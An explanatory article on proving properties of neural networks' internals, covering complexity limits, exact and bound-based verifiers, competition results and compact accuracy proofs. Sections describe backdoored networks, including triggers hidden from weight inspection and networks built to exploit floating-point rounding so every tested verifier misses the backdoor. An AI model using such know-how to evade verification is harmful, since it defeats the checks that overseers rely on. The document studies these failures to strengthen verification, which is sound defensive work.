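# Exact and approximate methods for checking the internals of neural networks, and which guarantees survive

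## What a guarantee about a network's internals is, and why it is expensive

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which are tuned in training until the function gives good answers on examples. Its builders have the complete formula but usually cannot predict what it will do on an input they have never tried. Researchers address this problem by studying the intermediate steps of the computation as well as the final answer. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people can understand, mostly through experiments. Formal verification, which grew out of the checking of hardware and software, uses proofs instead. A proof covers cases that nobody has tried, but the computation it requires grows so quickly with the size of the network that exact methods work only for small networks or narrow questions.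 Methods that need less computation can run on large models, but they give up some or all of the proof.

### The parts of a network

The adjustable values are the weights, and they stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way from input to output, so they change with every input. The computation runs in layers, each of which turns the activations of the layer before it into new ones. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest designs, a layer has the following form, in the notation of Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*:

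$$h^{(i)} = f^{(i)}\left(h^{(i-1)} W^{(i)} + b^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $h^{(i-1)}$ holds the incoming activations, $W^{(i)}$ the weights, and $b^{(i)}$ the biases, which are added constants. The function $f^{(i)}$ acts on each number separately. Verification research mostly uses the ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of $h^{(i)}$ is a neuron. Without the ReLUs, all the layers would combine into a single linear formula and checking would be easy. But each ReLU can be on or off, so $n$ of them allow up to $2^n$ combinations.

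Transformers, the design behind today's language models, alternate MLPs with layers of attention heads. For each token (a word or word fragment), an attention head computes how relevant the other tokens are, or only the earlier ones in most language models, and copies in their information, weighted by relevance. Heads multiply activations with each other and pass the results through an exponential, so the method of handling each ReLU's two cases separately does not carry over directly.

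### Guarantees, domains and specifications

A guarantee is a statement about a network that someone has proved for every case in a stated domain, or with a stated probability over a stated distribution. The domain is the set of inputs or internal values that the statement covers. The specification is the precise property that the check is meant to establish, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives its usual form:

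$$x \in \mathcal{D}_{in} \implies f(x) \in \mathcal{D}_{out}$$

The best-known example is adversarial robustness, which requires every image within a distance $\epsilon$ of a given image to get the same label. In practice, a verifier searches for a violation. As Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) describe it in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, the verifier takes a network, a condition on the inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, and returns "no" if some input meets the condition and produces an unsafe output.

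That form concerns inputs and outputs, but it can also express claims about internals. Hadad and colleagues study circuits, which are parts of a network's computation graph that supposedly produce a given behaviour. To check a circuit, they place a copy of it beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to try to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a tolerance $\delta$ for every input in a given region. The circuit and the full network together form a single larger network, so an ordinary verifier can handle them.

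A guarantee applies only within its domain. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit stays the same when someone edits, within limits, the dataset used to find it. This does not establish whether the circuit matches the network on new inputs, and the paper warns that people could mistake a certified explanation for a complete one. Guarantees also depend on arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits differences between a network in full precision and the same network as deployed, and its constructions mislead every sound verifier known to its authors.

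A verification method is sound if it never declares that a property holds when it does not, and complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. A program that answers "don't know" to everything is sound but useless. Trying every input in a finite domain is both sound and complete, but may take too long to finish. According to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), early verifiers had both properties but did not finish in reasonable time, while later ones commonly gave up completeness. That was the sensible property to give up, since a verifier that wrongly declares a network safe defeats its own purpose. Even when an algorithm is sound on paper, its implementation may not be. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that software bugs sometimes make verifiers unsound, which is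 one reason to have them produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### A network with one bad input

Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input and answers correctly on all inputs but one. A hidden behaviour like this, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, is called a backdoor. A full check runs the network on all $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, which is easy for a small network. The check either finds a bad input or gives a worst-case guarantee, which is one that holds for every input in the domain.

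A tester who tries 1,000 random inputs instead has about a 0.1% chance of hitting the bad one. The tester will almost always see 1,000 correct answers, and can then state with 95% confidence that the network errs on less than 0.3% of inputs. This statistical guarantee is correct, but it is compatible with no bad inputs, one, or about 3,000. An error rate below 0.3% may be good enough if inputs arrive at random from the distribution the tester used, but it gives no protection against an adversary who chooses the inputs.

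An average-case guarantee concerns the mean over the whole domain, for example that the network errs on exactly one input in 1,048,576. Although it tolerates rare failures, it can be harder to compute exactly than a worst-case guarantee. Barceló and colleagues fix some of the bits in an input and ask whether those bits determine the network's answer whatever the others are, which is a worst-case question. They also ask how many ways of filling in the other bits lead to a "yes", which amounts to an average. For a network with no hidden layers, the worst-case question has a fast algorithm, but the counting question is complete for #P, a class that theorists widely believe to be harder than NP. Sampling is attractive because it approximates the average without solving the counting problem.

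Every extra input bit doubles the number of inputs a full check must cover. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, and the number of such images has 237 digits, so a worst-case guarantee for a network that takes them has to use the weights. Sometimes the weights make a trigger easy to find. Suppose a network with 20 input bits misbehaves through one neuron, which has weight +1 on each bit that is 1 in the trigger, weight −1 on each bit that is 0, and bias $1-k$, where $k$ is the number of ones. The neuron's sum is 1 on the trigger and zero or less on every other input, so a person can find the trigger by reading the 20 weights, without running the network. Trained networks are rarely this easy to read, and under cryptographic assumptions it is possible to hide a trigger from every efficient algorithm that reads the weights.

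### Three kinds of cheap replacement

A relaxation replaces the exact problem with an easier one that covers at least all of its cases. Suppose two neurons both compute $x$, for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference. The true output is always 0. A method that tracks only the range of each neuron does not record that the two are equal, so it can only place the output between −1 and 1. That is enough to prove that the output is below 2, but not that it is below 0.5, although both are true. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production* splits the reasoning into a proof that the specification holds for the simplified network and a proof that the simplified network covers everything the original can do. Together, these prove that the specification holds for the original network.

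A relaxation loses tightness, the closeness of the proved bound to the true value. The loss accumulates from layer to layer, and in a deep network the bound may be vacuous, meaning true but too weak to be useful. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports a theoretical limit on reducing this loss: unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can always certify even a fixed fraction of the robustness radius that an exact method would certify.

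Sampling provides a statistical guarantee on the sampled distribution but no worst-case guarantee. The statistical guarantee no longer holds when the distribution changes, which happens often in safety work because the inputs of interest are ones nobody collected.

A heuristic keeps neither kind of guarantee. Its answer may still be right, and on large models a heuristic is often the only available method. By Hadad and colleagues' account, most circuit discovery is heuristic. Researchers compare the circuit with the network on a limited set of inputs and take agreement as a sign of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network actually computes. In Hadad and colleagues' experiments on vision models, even infinitesimal changes to the input made circuits found this way unfaithful. Heuristics are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. A single input on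 which the network violates its specification proves a fault, however it was found, but failing to find such an input does not prove that none exists.

### What NP-hardness settles

NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that a computer can check quickly. A bad input is such a certificate, because running the network on it shows whether it is bad. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates efficiently into it, so a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Finding a bad input for a ReLU network is NP-hard. Proving that none exists is coNP-hard, the equivalent for problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable certificates, and in general nobody knows a short certificate that no bad input exists.

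*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows where the hardness comes from by building a network from 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. Every clause gets four ReLUs. Three of them add 1/3 to the output for each condition that holds, and the fourth subtracts whatever part of their sum exceeds 1/3. A clause with at least one true condition contributes exactly 1/3, and a clause with none contributes 0. Inputs between 0 and 1 can't raise the maximum output, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. With $m$ clauses, the output reaches $m/3$ exactly when some assignment satisfies them all. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether the output stays below $m/3$ could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

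The networks in such proofs can be very simple. Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that one hidden layer, one output and three distinct values for the weights and biases are enough. They also repaired flaws in earlier proofs.

These theorems concern the worst case. If P and NP differ, no algorithm can be fast on every network, but the networks that defeat such an algorithm encode logic puzzles and were not produced by training. Training might produce networks that are much easier to check, or the hard networks might be hard only because of precise relationships among their weights. Soltanalian tested the second idea by adding random noise to every weight. At a small fixed noise level, the noise changes the correct answer with a probability of at most $e^{-m/8}$, so the hard cases remain. The theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard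 to check, as the paper states explicitly, and how hard they are is an empirical question. As of 2025, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, networks of more than a few million neurons were still a challenge for verifiers. Networks trained for robustness are easier to check.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness does not specify how slow the best algorithm must be. For that, theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the assumption that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it with AI-generated proofs. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that also counts the solutions, with a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *An elementary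 refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page elementary proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass produced a month later.

Some results about networks relied on the hypothesis and no longer have a proof. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied the brute-force method that enumerates every region of input space on which a network is linear. For $\ell$ layers, $d$ inputs and at most $n$ neurons per hidden layer, the time grows roughly as $n^{(\ell-1)d}$. They showed that this is essentially optimal if the hypothesis holds, a conclusion that may still be true but is now unproven. The theorist Lance Fortnow makes the same point about the hypothesis's consequences in general in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The NP-hardness results of Froese and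 colleagues did not use the hypothesis, so they still hold.

Verifiers have not become faster either. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a verification query would probably add too many as well, since each arithmetic step in the network needs variables of its own. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

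Whether P equals NP is still an open question. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch gives two reasons people think they differ. Many have looked for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed, and a single success would make all of NP easy. Neither reason is a proof, and years of failed attempts were also part of the case for the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

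### Nothing important may bypass the structure

Suppose a tool can recognise one kind of structure inside networks, such as a search process that compares possible plans. It finds one in a network, and engineers confirm that the process ranks plans by a harmless criterion. This is reassuring only if the network does no other planning in a form the tool can't recognise. Similarly, a researcher could fully explain how the 20-bit network gets 1,048,575 answers right without noticing the neuron that makes the last one wrong.

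So a detector of internal structure has to show that the structure is present, that it works as described, and that the rest of the network cannot meaningfully change the result on the stated domain. The last claim takes so much work to verify because it covers every case in that domain. Understanding each part in isolation does not establish it, since every weight and neuron is already simple and networks are still hard to understand.

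Hadad and colleagues turn a version of this requirement into a specification. They use patching, which replaces internal activations with other values to see what the output depends on. Ordinary patching tries a few replacement values. Their method holds a reference input fixed, lets the activations outside the circuit take every combination of values that some input in the domain could produce, and requires the output to stay within $\delta$ of the full network's. A proof of this rules out a bypass, up to $\delta$, but only for the reference inputs on the list. Finding the smallest circuit that passes such a test is itself a hard problem.

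### Whether large networks allow such proofs

Advocates of formal methods in interpretability want engineers to be able to guarantee, for example, that a component cannot become active on a certain domain, or that an edit removes a fault and leaves all other behaviour on that domain unchanged. Experiments can refute such claims but cannot establish them. Their aim is closer to what engineers do with ordinary software when they prove that particular routines in a web browser never access memory they should not, without proving the whole browser free of faults. Advocates do not generally hope to prove that a language model never produces harmful text, since nobody can write that specification down and the space of prompts is too large.

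AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) doubts that large models allow explanations of the necessary kind. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, the article argues, the model could probably have been far smaller. Compression also discards edge cases, where the risks often are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hypothesize that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, though this does not imply that the explanations are short.

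The objection seems right if the goal is a brief account of everything a model does, but a guarantee can require less. The trigger neuron in the 20-bit example is enough to settle one question, though it explains nothing else about the network, and a computer can check a proof that no person would read. The point about edge cases is harder to answer, because a worst-case proof must also cover rare inputs. If a network handles them through thousands of unrelated exceptions, the proof must deal with each one and may take about as much computation as trying every input.

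## Verifying robustness: exact search, bounds and attacks

Researchers have put more work into proving adversarial robustness than into any other property of neural networks. The usual measure of distance between two images is the largest difference in any single colour value. With $\epsilon = 1/255$, each value can stay the same or move one step up or down on its scale from 0 to 255. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so up to $3^{3072}$ digital images lie within that distance of it, a number with 1,466 digits. Verifiers treat the values as real numbers, so they must cover a continuous box of images.

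Let $f_c(x)$ be the network's score for the correct label $c$ and $f_j(x)$ its score for another label $j$. The network is robust at the image $x_0$ if

$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left(f_c(x) - f_j(x)\right) > 0 \quad \text{for every } j \ne c$$

One extra linear layer makes this difference, the margin, the output of a network. Verification then means checking whether the smallest output over a box of inputs is positive. An attack searches for an input with a low margin, so the margin it finds is always at or above the true minimum. A bound is a number proven to be at or below that minimum. A positive bound proves robustness and a negative margin refutes it, but if neither is found, only an exact search is guaranteed to settle the question.

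### Exact search

A verifier first computes a range $[l, u]$ for the input $z$ to each ReLU over all network inputs in the box. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU is always on and passes $z$ along unchanged. If $u \le 0$, it is always off. In both cases it is linear on this box and adds no difficulty. Each undecided ReLU, with $l < 0 < u$, can double the work, because the verifier may have to solve the rest of the problem once with it on and once with it off.

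Mixed-integer linear programming expresses each such choice as a variable. An undecided ReLU with input $z$ and output $y$ gets a switch $a$, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l(1-a)$$

If $a = 1$, these constraints force $y = z$, and if $a = 0$, they force $y = 0$. A general-purpose solver then minimises the margin. It can often rule out many switch settings at once, though in the worst case it must check nearly all of them. As *No Soundness in the Real World* notes, some verifiers first run a sound method that takes little compute. This narrows the ranges, which leaves fewer ReLUs undecided and so fewer switches.

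The solver in *Reluplex* (2017) extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method for systems of linear inequalities. The solver's main idea, as described in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), is to allow a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily mismatched, fix the mismatches as it goes, and split a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to.

A two-neuron network shows how this works. Let

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1]$$

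This network computes the absolute value of $x$, so its true range is $[0, 1]$. Suppose the query is whether $y$ can reach 1.5. The solver might start from $x = 0$ with the first ReLU's output at 1.5 and the second's at 0. The sum is right, but a ReLU can't output 1.5 when its input is 0. Correcting that output makes the sum wrong, and correcting the sum violates a ReLU constraint again. After some rounds of this, the solver splits the problem into two cases. If $x \ge 0$, then $y = x$, and if $x \le 0$, then $y = -x$. In both cases $y$ is at most 1, so the solver has proved that $y$ can't reach 1.5.

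*Reluplex* tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons, which makes it an order of magnitude larger than those earlier techniques could handle. Three hundred ReLUs allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$ on-off combinations, so the solver must have skipped nearly all of them. Even so, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

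### Interval and linear bounds

Interval bound propagation is the sound method that needs the least computation, about as much as running the network twice. It starts with the range of each input and works forward through the network. To find the lowest possible value of a neuron's weighted sum, it uses the low end of each incoming range where the weight is positive and the high end where the weight is negative. It does the opposite to find the highest value. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero.

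In the two-neuron network, $x$ and $-x$ both range over $[-1, 1]$, so each ReLU outputs a value in $[0, 1]$ and the sum lies in $[0, 2]$. This bound is sound but twice as wide as the exact range. An output of 2 would need $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ at the same time. Splitting the domain at $x = 0$ gives the exact range, $[0, 1]$. On $[-1, 0]$ the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second ranges over $[0, 1]$, and on $[0, 1]$ the roles swap.

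Linear bound propagation, the method behind a verifier called CROWN, keeps track of shared inputs. It traps each undecided ReLU between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

To bound the network's output from below, the method works backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each ReLU that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. This leaves a linear function of the input, which is trivial to minimize over a box. The ranges $l$ and $u$ for hidden neurons come from running the same procedure on the earlier layers.

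For the two-neuron network, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, which sum to 1 because the $x$ terms cancel. With $\alpha = 0$ for both ReLUs, the lower bound is 0, so linear bounds give $[0, 1]$ without splitting.

Linear bounds aren't always this tight. Suppose two ReLUs both receive $x$, again between −1 and 1, and the output is their difference, which is always 0. Intervals give $[-1, 1]$. Linear bounds with $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$ give the same result, because they use the lower line for one ReLU and the upper line for the other. With $\alpha = 1/2$ the lines are parallel and the result is $[-1/2, 1/2]$, the tightest this relaxation can give. Every value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a program can search for a good value, and a poor search only makes the bound looser. $\alpha$-CROWN searches by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights.

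### Branch and bound

Splitting on the sign of $x$ settles the last example. The difference is $x - x = 0$ for $x \ge 0$, where both ReLUs equal $x$, and it is also 0 for $x \le 0$, where both are off. Branch and bound computes quick bounds and splits only where they are too loose. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, uses this method. It first computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU, treats the on and off cases as separate subproblems, and bounds each one. It drops every subproblem whose bound is positive and splits the others again until none remain, it finds a real counterexample, or time runs out.

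A split on a hidden ReLU causes a technical problem. The condition $z \ge 0$ cuts out an irregular region of the input box, and linear bounds can only minimise over the box itself. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) solves this with a multiplier:

$$\min_{x \in \text{box},\; z(x) \ge 0} f(x) \;\ge\; \min_{x \in \text{box}} \left( f(x) - \beta\, z(x) \right) \quad \text{for any } \beta \ge 0$$

The inequality holds because $\beta z(x)$ is never negative where the condition is met, so subtracting it can only lower the value. Suppose $f(x) = x$ on $[-1, 1]$ with the condition $x \ge 0$. Ignoring the condition gives a bound of −1. With $\beta = 1$ the bound is $x - x = 0$, which is exact, and with $\beta = 2$ it is −1 again, which is still valid. Since every nonnegative $\beta$ gives a valid bound, the program can tune $\beta$ by gradient ascent too, and a graphics processor can handle many subproblems at once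 without calling a slow linear solver. *Beta-CROWN* describes the result as a complete verifier if it runs to the end and a strong incomplete one if it is stopped early, since the worst bound among the remaining subproblems is valid for the whole box.

The number of splits can still grow exponentially, and much later research aims to avoid some of them. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) uses linear constraints to cut away parts of a subproblem that need no further checking. On networks that certify a controller's stability, this more than halved both the problem size and the running time.

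### Attacks

An adversarial attack searches directly for a counterexample. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point in the box and takes a small step in the direction in which the margin falls fastest. If the step leaves the box, PGD moves the point back inside. It repeats this for perhaps a hundred steps, then restarts from another random point. Each step takes roughly as much computation as a training step, so attacks can run on networks of any size.

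A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, but one could still use attacks as a test that answers "robust" whenever they find no counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* observes that such a test never rejects a robust network. Its only errors are the dangerous ones, where it passes a network because the attacks missed a counterexample.

For years, failed attacks misled people into thinking networks were robust. Defensive distillation, a defence from the mid-2010s, trained a network on the softened output probabilities of another network, and the attacks of the time mostly failed against it. The training had pushed the network's scores so far apart that the gradient those attacks followed was almost zero. The counterexamples were still there, and researchers found them for nearly every input by following the gradient of the raw scores instead. Many later defences failed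 in much the same way, because they made counterexamples harder to find with the attacks their inventors tried but didn't remove them.

Sampling can mislead in the same way, as the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, has shown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports results for SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs evenly, optimises from the most promising ones and answers "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On 1,080 specifications for small text classifiers, SobolBox answered "holds" 795 times. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 433 of the specifications and found counterexamples to the other 647. When the organisers replayed counterexamples with a small numerical tolerance, they rejected 382 of SobolBox's 795 "holds" answers.

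### What verifiers can do today

The competition gives each tool a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Each tool runs on one rented machine with at most one graphics processor. Alpha-beta-CROWN has won every year from 2021 to 2026. The table gives its 2025 results, as Kaulen and colleagues report them. "Settled" counts both proofs and counterexamples.

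| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time per query | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% of 186 |
| safeNLP, text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 100% of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100, images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 64.5% of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 87.5% of 200 |
| VGG16, images | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min on average | 100% of 18 |
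| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 62.5% of 200 |

Verifiers have improved greatly on ACAS Xu. Three tools settled all 186 queries, and alpha-beta-CROWN needed less than nine seconds for many of them, including about six seconds of start-up time. The figures for the two middle image benchmarks understate what the tools can do, because the proposers had removed images that the basic CROWN method could already verify. The figure for VGG16 can make the tools look more capable than they are, because some of its 18 queries let only a few pixels change, and a small change leaves most ReLUs fixed as active or inactive even in a large network.

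The number of undecided ReLUs predicts verification time better than network size does. The Relusplitter benchmark demonstrates this by rewriting networks, including some from ACAS Xu, so that they compute exactly the same function with more undecided ReLUs. The tool nnenum settled every ordinary ACAS Xu query but only 10.9% of the Relusplitter queries, while alpha-beta-CROWN settled 77.7% of them. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends partly on how the weights express the function. Training networks to be verifiable may help, but verification can still take a lot of computing. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 60,000 queries on image classifiers trained this way. With 1,000 seconds for each query, alpha-beta-CROWN left 2,994 unsettled, including 14% of those for one network. Those timeouts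 alone add up to about 35 days of computing.

Some verifiers in the competition have also reported false proofs. Alpha-beta-CROWN's developers contributed a benchmark of 50 queries with planted counterexamples that PGD tends to miss. Their own tool found all 50. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, found 30 and wrongly reported proofs for 12 others, while CORA found none and reported 18 false proofs. On the CIFAR-100 networks, NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, reported that 190 of the 200 specifications held, but alpha-beta-CROWN had counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 of NNV's answers were wrong. These errors probably have a different cause. NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and a "holds" from that method is a much weaker claim than a proof.

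By 2026 the competition had grown to thirteen ranked tools. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built over two months by having Claude Code write the code. AI has evidently made good verifiers much easier to build. It also makes separately checkable proofs more valuable, since fewer people will have read the verifier's code. Kaulen and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term requirement for the competition.

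### Transformers

The transformers in the table are tiny, with two or three layers of three attention heads each. Their designers also replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to bound. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the queries allow a change of just 1/255. Alpha-beta-CROWN still left 75 of the 200 queries open and proved the other 125. No tool found a counterexample, which is unsurprising because the proposers had already removed every image on which a long PGD attack succeeded.

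Splitting helps less with attention than with ReLUs because the exponentials and products stay curved on every piece, so each split reduces the error without eliminating it. A small input space does help. One benchmark includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some with transformer parts, but only five inputs can vary, and three tools settled all 21 queries.

These methods are far from working on language models. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), formal verification still applies only to small networks, and nobody has a mathematical model that adequately describes which changes to a text preserve its meaning. The same work predicts that checking individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible.

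The safeNLP benchmark shows why it is hard to verify that a classifier treats sentences with the same meaning alike. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with 4,000 parameters sorts the lists, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the lists for a set of generated paraphrases. A verifier can prove that the classifier gives every list in the box the same label. But the proof doesn't cover the language model, and a paraphrase that wasn't generated may fall outside the box.

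### Real numbers and floating-point hardware

Most verifiers model a network as computing with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after every operation. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluating $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ from left to right gives 0, because the 1 is lost in the first step, but doing the subtraction first gives 1.

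*No Soundness in the Real World* builds neurons from such sums and connects them to a backdoor in a handwritten-digit classifier. One resulting network classifies 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit. Another scores 98.11% on a graphics processor when it receives images in batches of ten, but 0.11% on the same processor when it receives them one at a time. All ten verifier configurations tested against a precision-dependent backdoor missed it.

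These networks are sabotaged. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually shifts the outputs very little, so a proof with a comfortable margin probably still holds after deployment. But that is weaker than the guarantee the proof was supposed to provide, and it doesn't cover networks designed to deceive the verifier.

Some tools, such as PyRAT from the French research agency CEA, widen their bounds at each step to allow for rounding. The resulting guarantee holds for the network computed with real numbers, but it covers the deployed network only if the hardware adds numbers in the order assumed during verification. *No Soundness in the Real World* therefore suggests fixing the order, precision and rounding in deployment and computing the bounds in exactly the same way. Another approach is to verify the program code itself, including its actual number formats, but *Floating-Point Neural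 Network Verification at the Software Level* notes that tools for this scale poorly to large networks.

Counterexamples have the same problem. In 2025 the competition's organisers found some that violated a specification on one machine but not on another. Ladner and colleagues explain that since 2026 the organisers have replayed every counterexample in one fixed software environment. A counterexample that falls short of violating the specification there by less than $10^{-4}$ still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. The organisers call this a compromise because the fixed environment also rounds.

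### What a robustness proof leaves out

Robustness concerns only whether the answer changes, so a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. Robustness is also local. Proofs for 200 photographs cover only a small box of inputs around each one, and images with a bright corner patch that triggers a backdoor lie outside all of these boxes. Specifications can cover wider regions when the input has few dimensions. One benchmark covers every state, within fixed limits, of control systems with two to six variables, and alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 12 of its queries.

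The proofs also don't explain why the output stays the same. A finished branch-and-bound run produces a list of subproblems, sometimes a very long one, with a positive number for each. Two networks that agree on the whole box get the same verdict even if one recognises the object and the other relies on the background. Verifiers can check a claim about internals once somebody has written it as a condition on numbers, as Hadad and colleagues did for circuits. Nobody yet knows how to write such a condition for a claim about a network's goals.

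## Compact proofs of a small transformer's accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out by experiment how a small transformer does its task, then used that explanation to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over every possible input. A good explanation shows which inputs the network handles in the same way, so a proof can deal with them together instead of one by one. A robustness proof, by contrast, covers small regions around particular inputs and doesn't require an explanation of how the network works.

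### The task and the theorem

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task they call Max-of-K, here with K = 4. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The task has $64^4$ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to try them all. They trained each transformer from a different random seed on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, a transformer answers 99.92% of all inputs correctly.

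The theorem about a network $M$ has the form

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M)$$

where $C$ is a program that computes a number from the weights, and the accuracy is the share of all $64^4$ inputs that the network answers correctly. A mathematical argument, written once, shows that the inequality holds for any weights whatsoever. Running $C$ on a particular network then gives the guarantee for that network. Anyone who wants to check the result has to run $C$ again, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in $C$. The argument treats all numbers as real numbers, and they leave the rounding of actual hardware to future work.

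A program that always returns 0 gives a sound but uselessly low lower bound on accuracy. Trying every input gives the true accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues wrote this exhaustive proof strategy and 101 others that use some of what they had learned about the weights.

### How the network finds the largest number

Each of the four numbers is a token, and the network gives its answer at the position of the last one. The attention head weights each token by the exponential of a relevance score. In the trained networks, this score hardly depends on the last token's value. It rises by about 1.236 when the attended token is larger by 1, which multiplies that token's weight by $e^{1.236} \approx 3.44$. If the largest token is 50 and the next largest is 49, with the others far below, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention. If the next largest is 47, the 50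 gets about 98%.

The head then copies what it attends to, so a token raises the output score of its own value more than that of any other value. This fails for tokens below about 7, but sequences containing only such tokens are roughly 0.01% of the total. Token order matters very little. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The direct path, which carries the last token to the output, bypassing the attention head, also contributes little.

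The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last token and a column for each token attended to. This table is close to rank one, which means a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row reproduces nearly all of it. The table's largest singular value, which measures the strength of this column-times-row pattern, is about 620 times the second largest.

### From trying every input to trying pairs

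The cubic proof, so called because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, needs surprisingly little of this. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that its only insight is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token. The proof treats everything else as error.

In the sequence (5, 30, 60, 12), the largest token is 60 and the last is 12. The proof considers simpler sequences that keep these two and fill the remaining places with at most one other value from the original, such as (5, 5, 60, 12) and (30, 30, 60, 12). Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all of these, it is also right on the original. The head outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of 5 and 30 can do no more harm than the worse of the two alone. The proof has to keep the 60 because a cruder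 argument about weighted averages would allow all the attention to go to the wrong tokens, giving a bound of 0%. There are at most $64^3$ = 262,144 combinations of largest, last and other token, and the program assumes the least favourable order for each.

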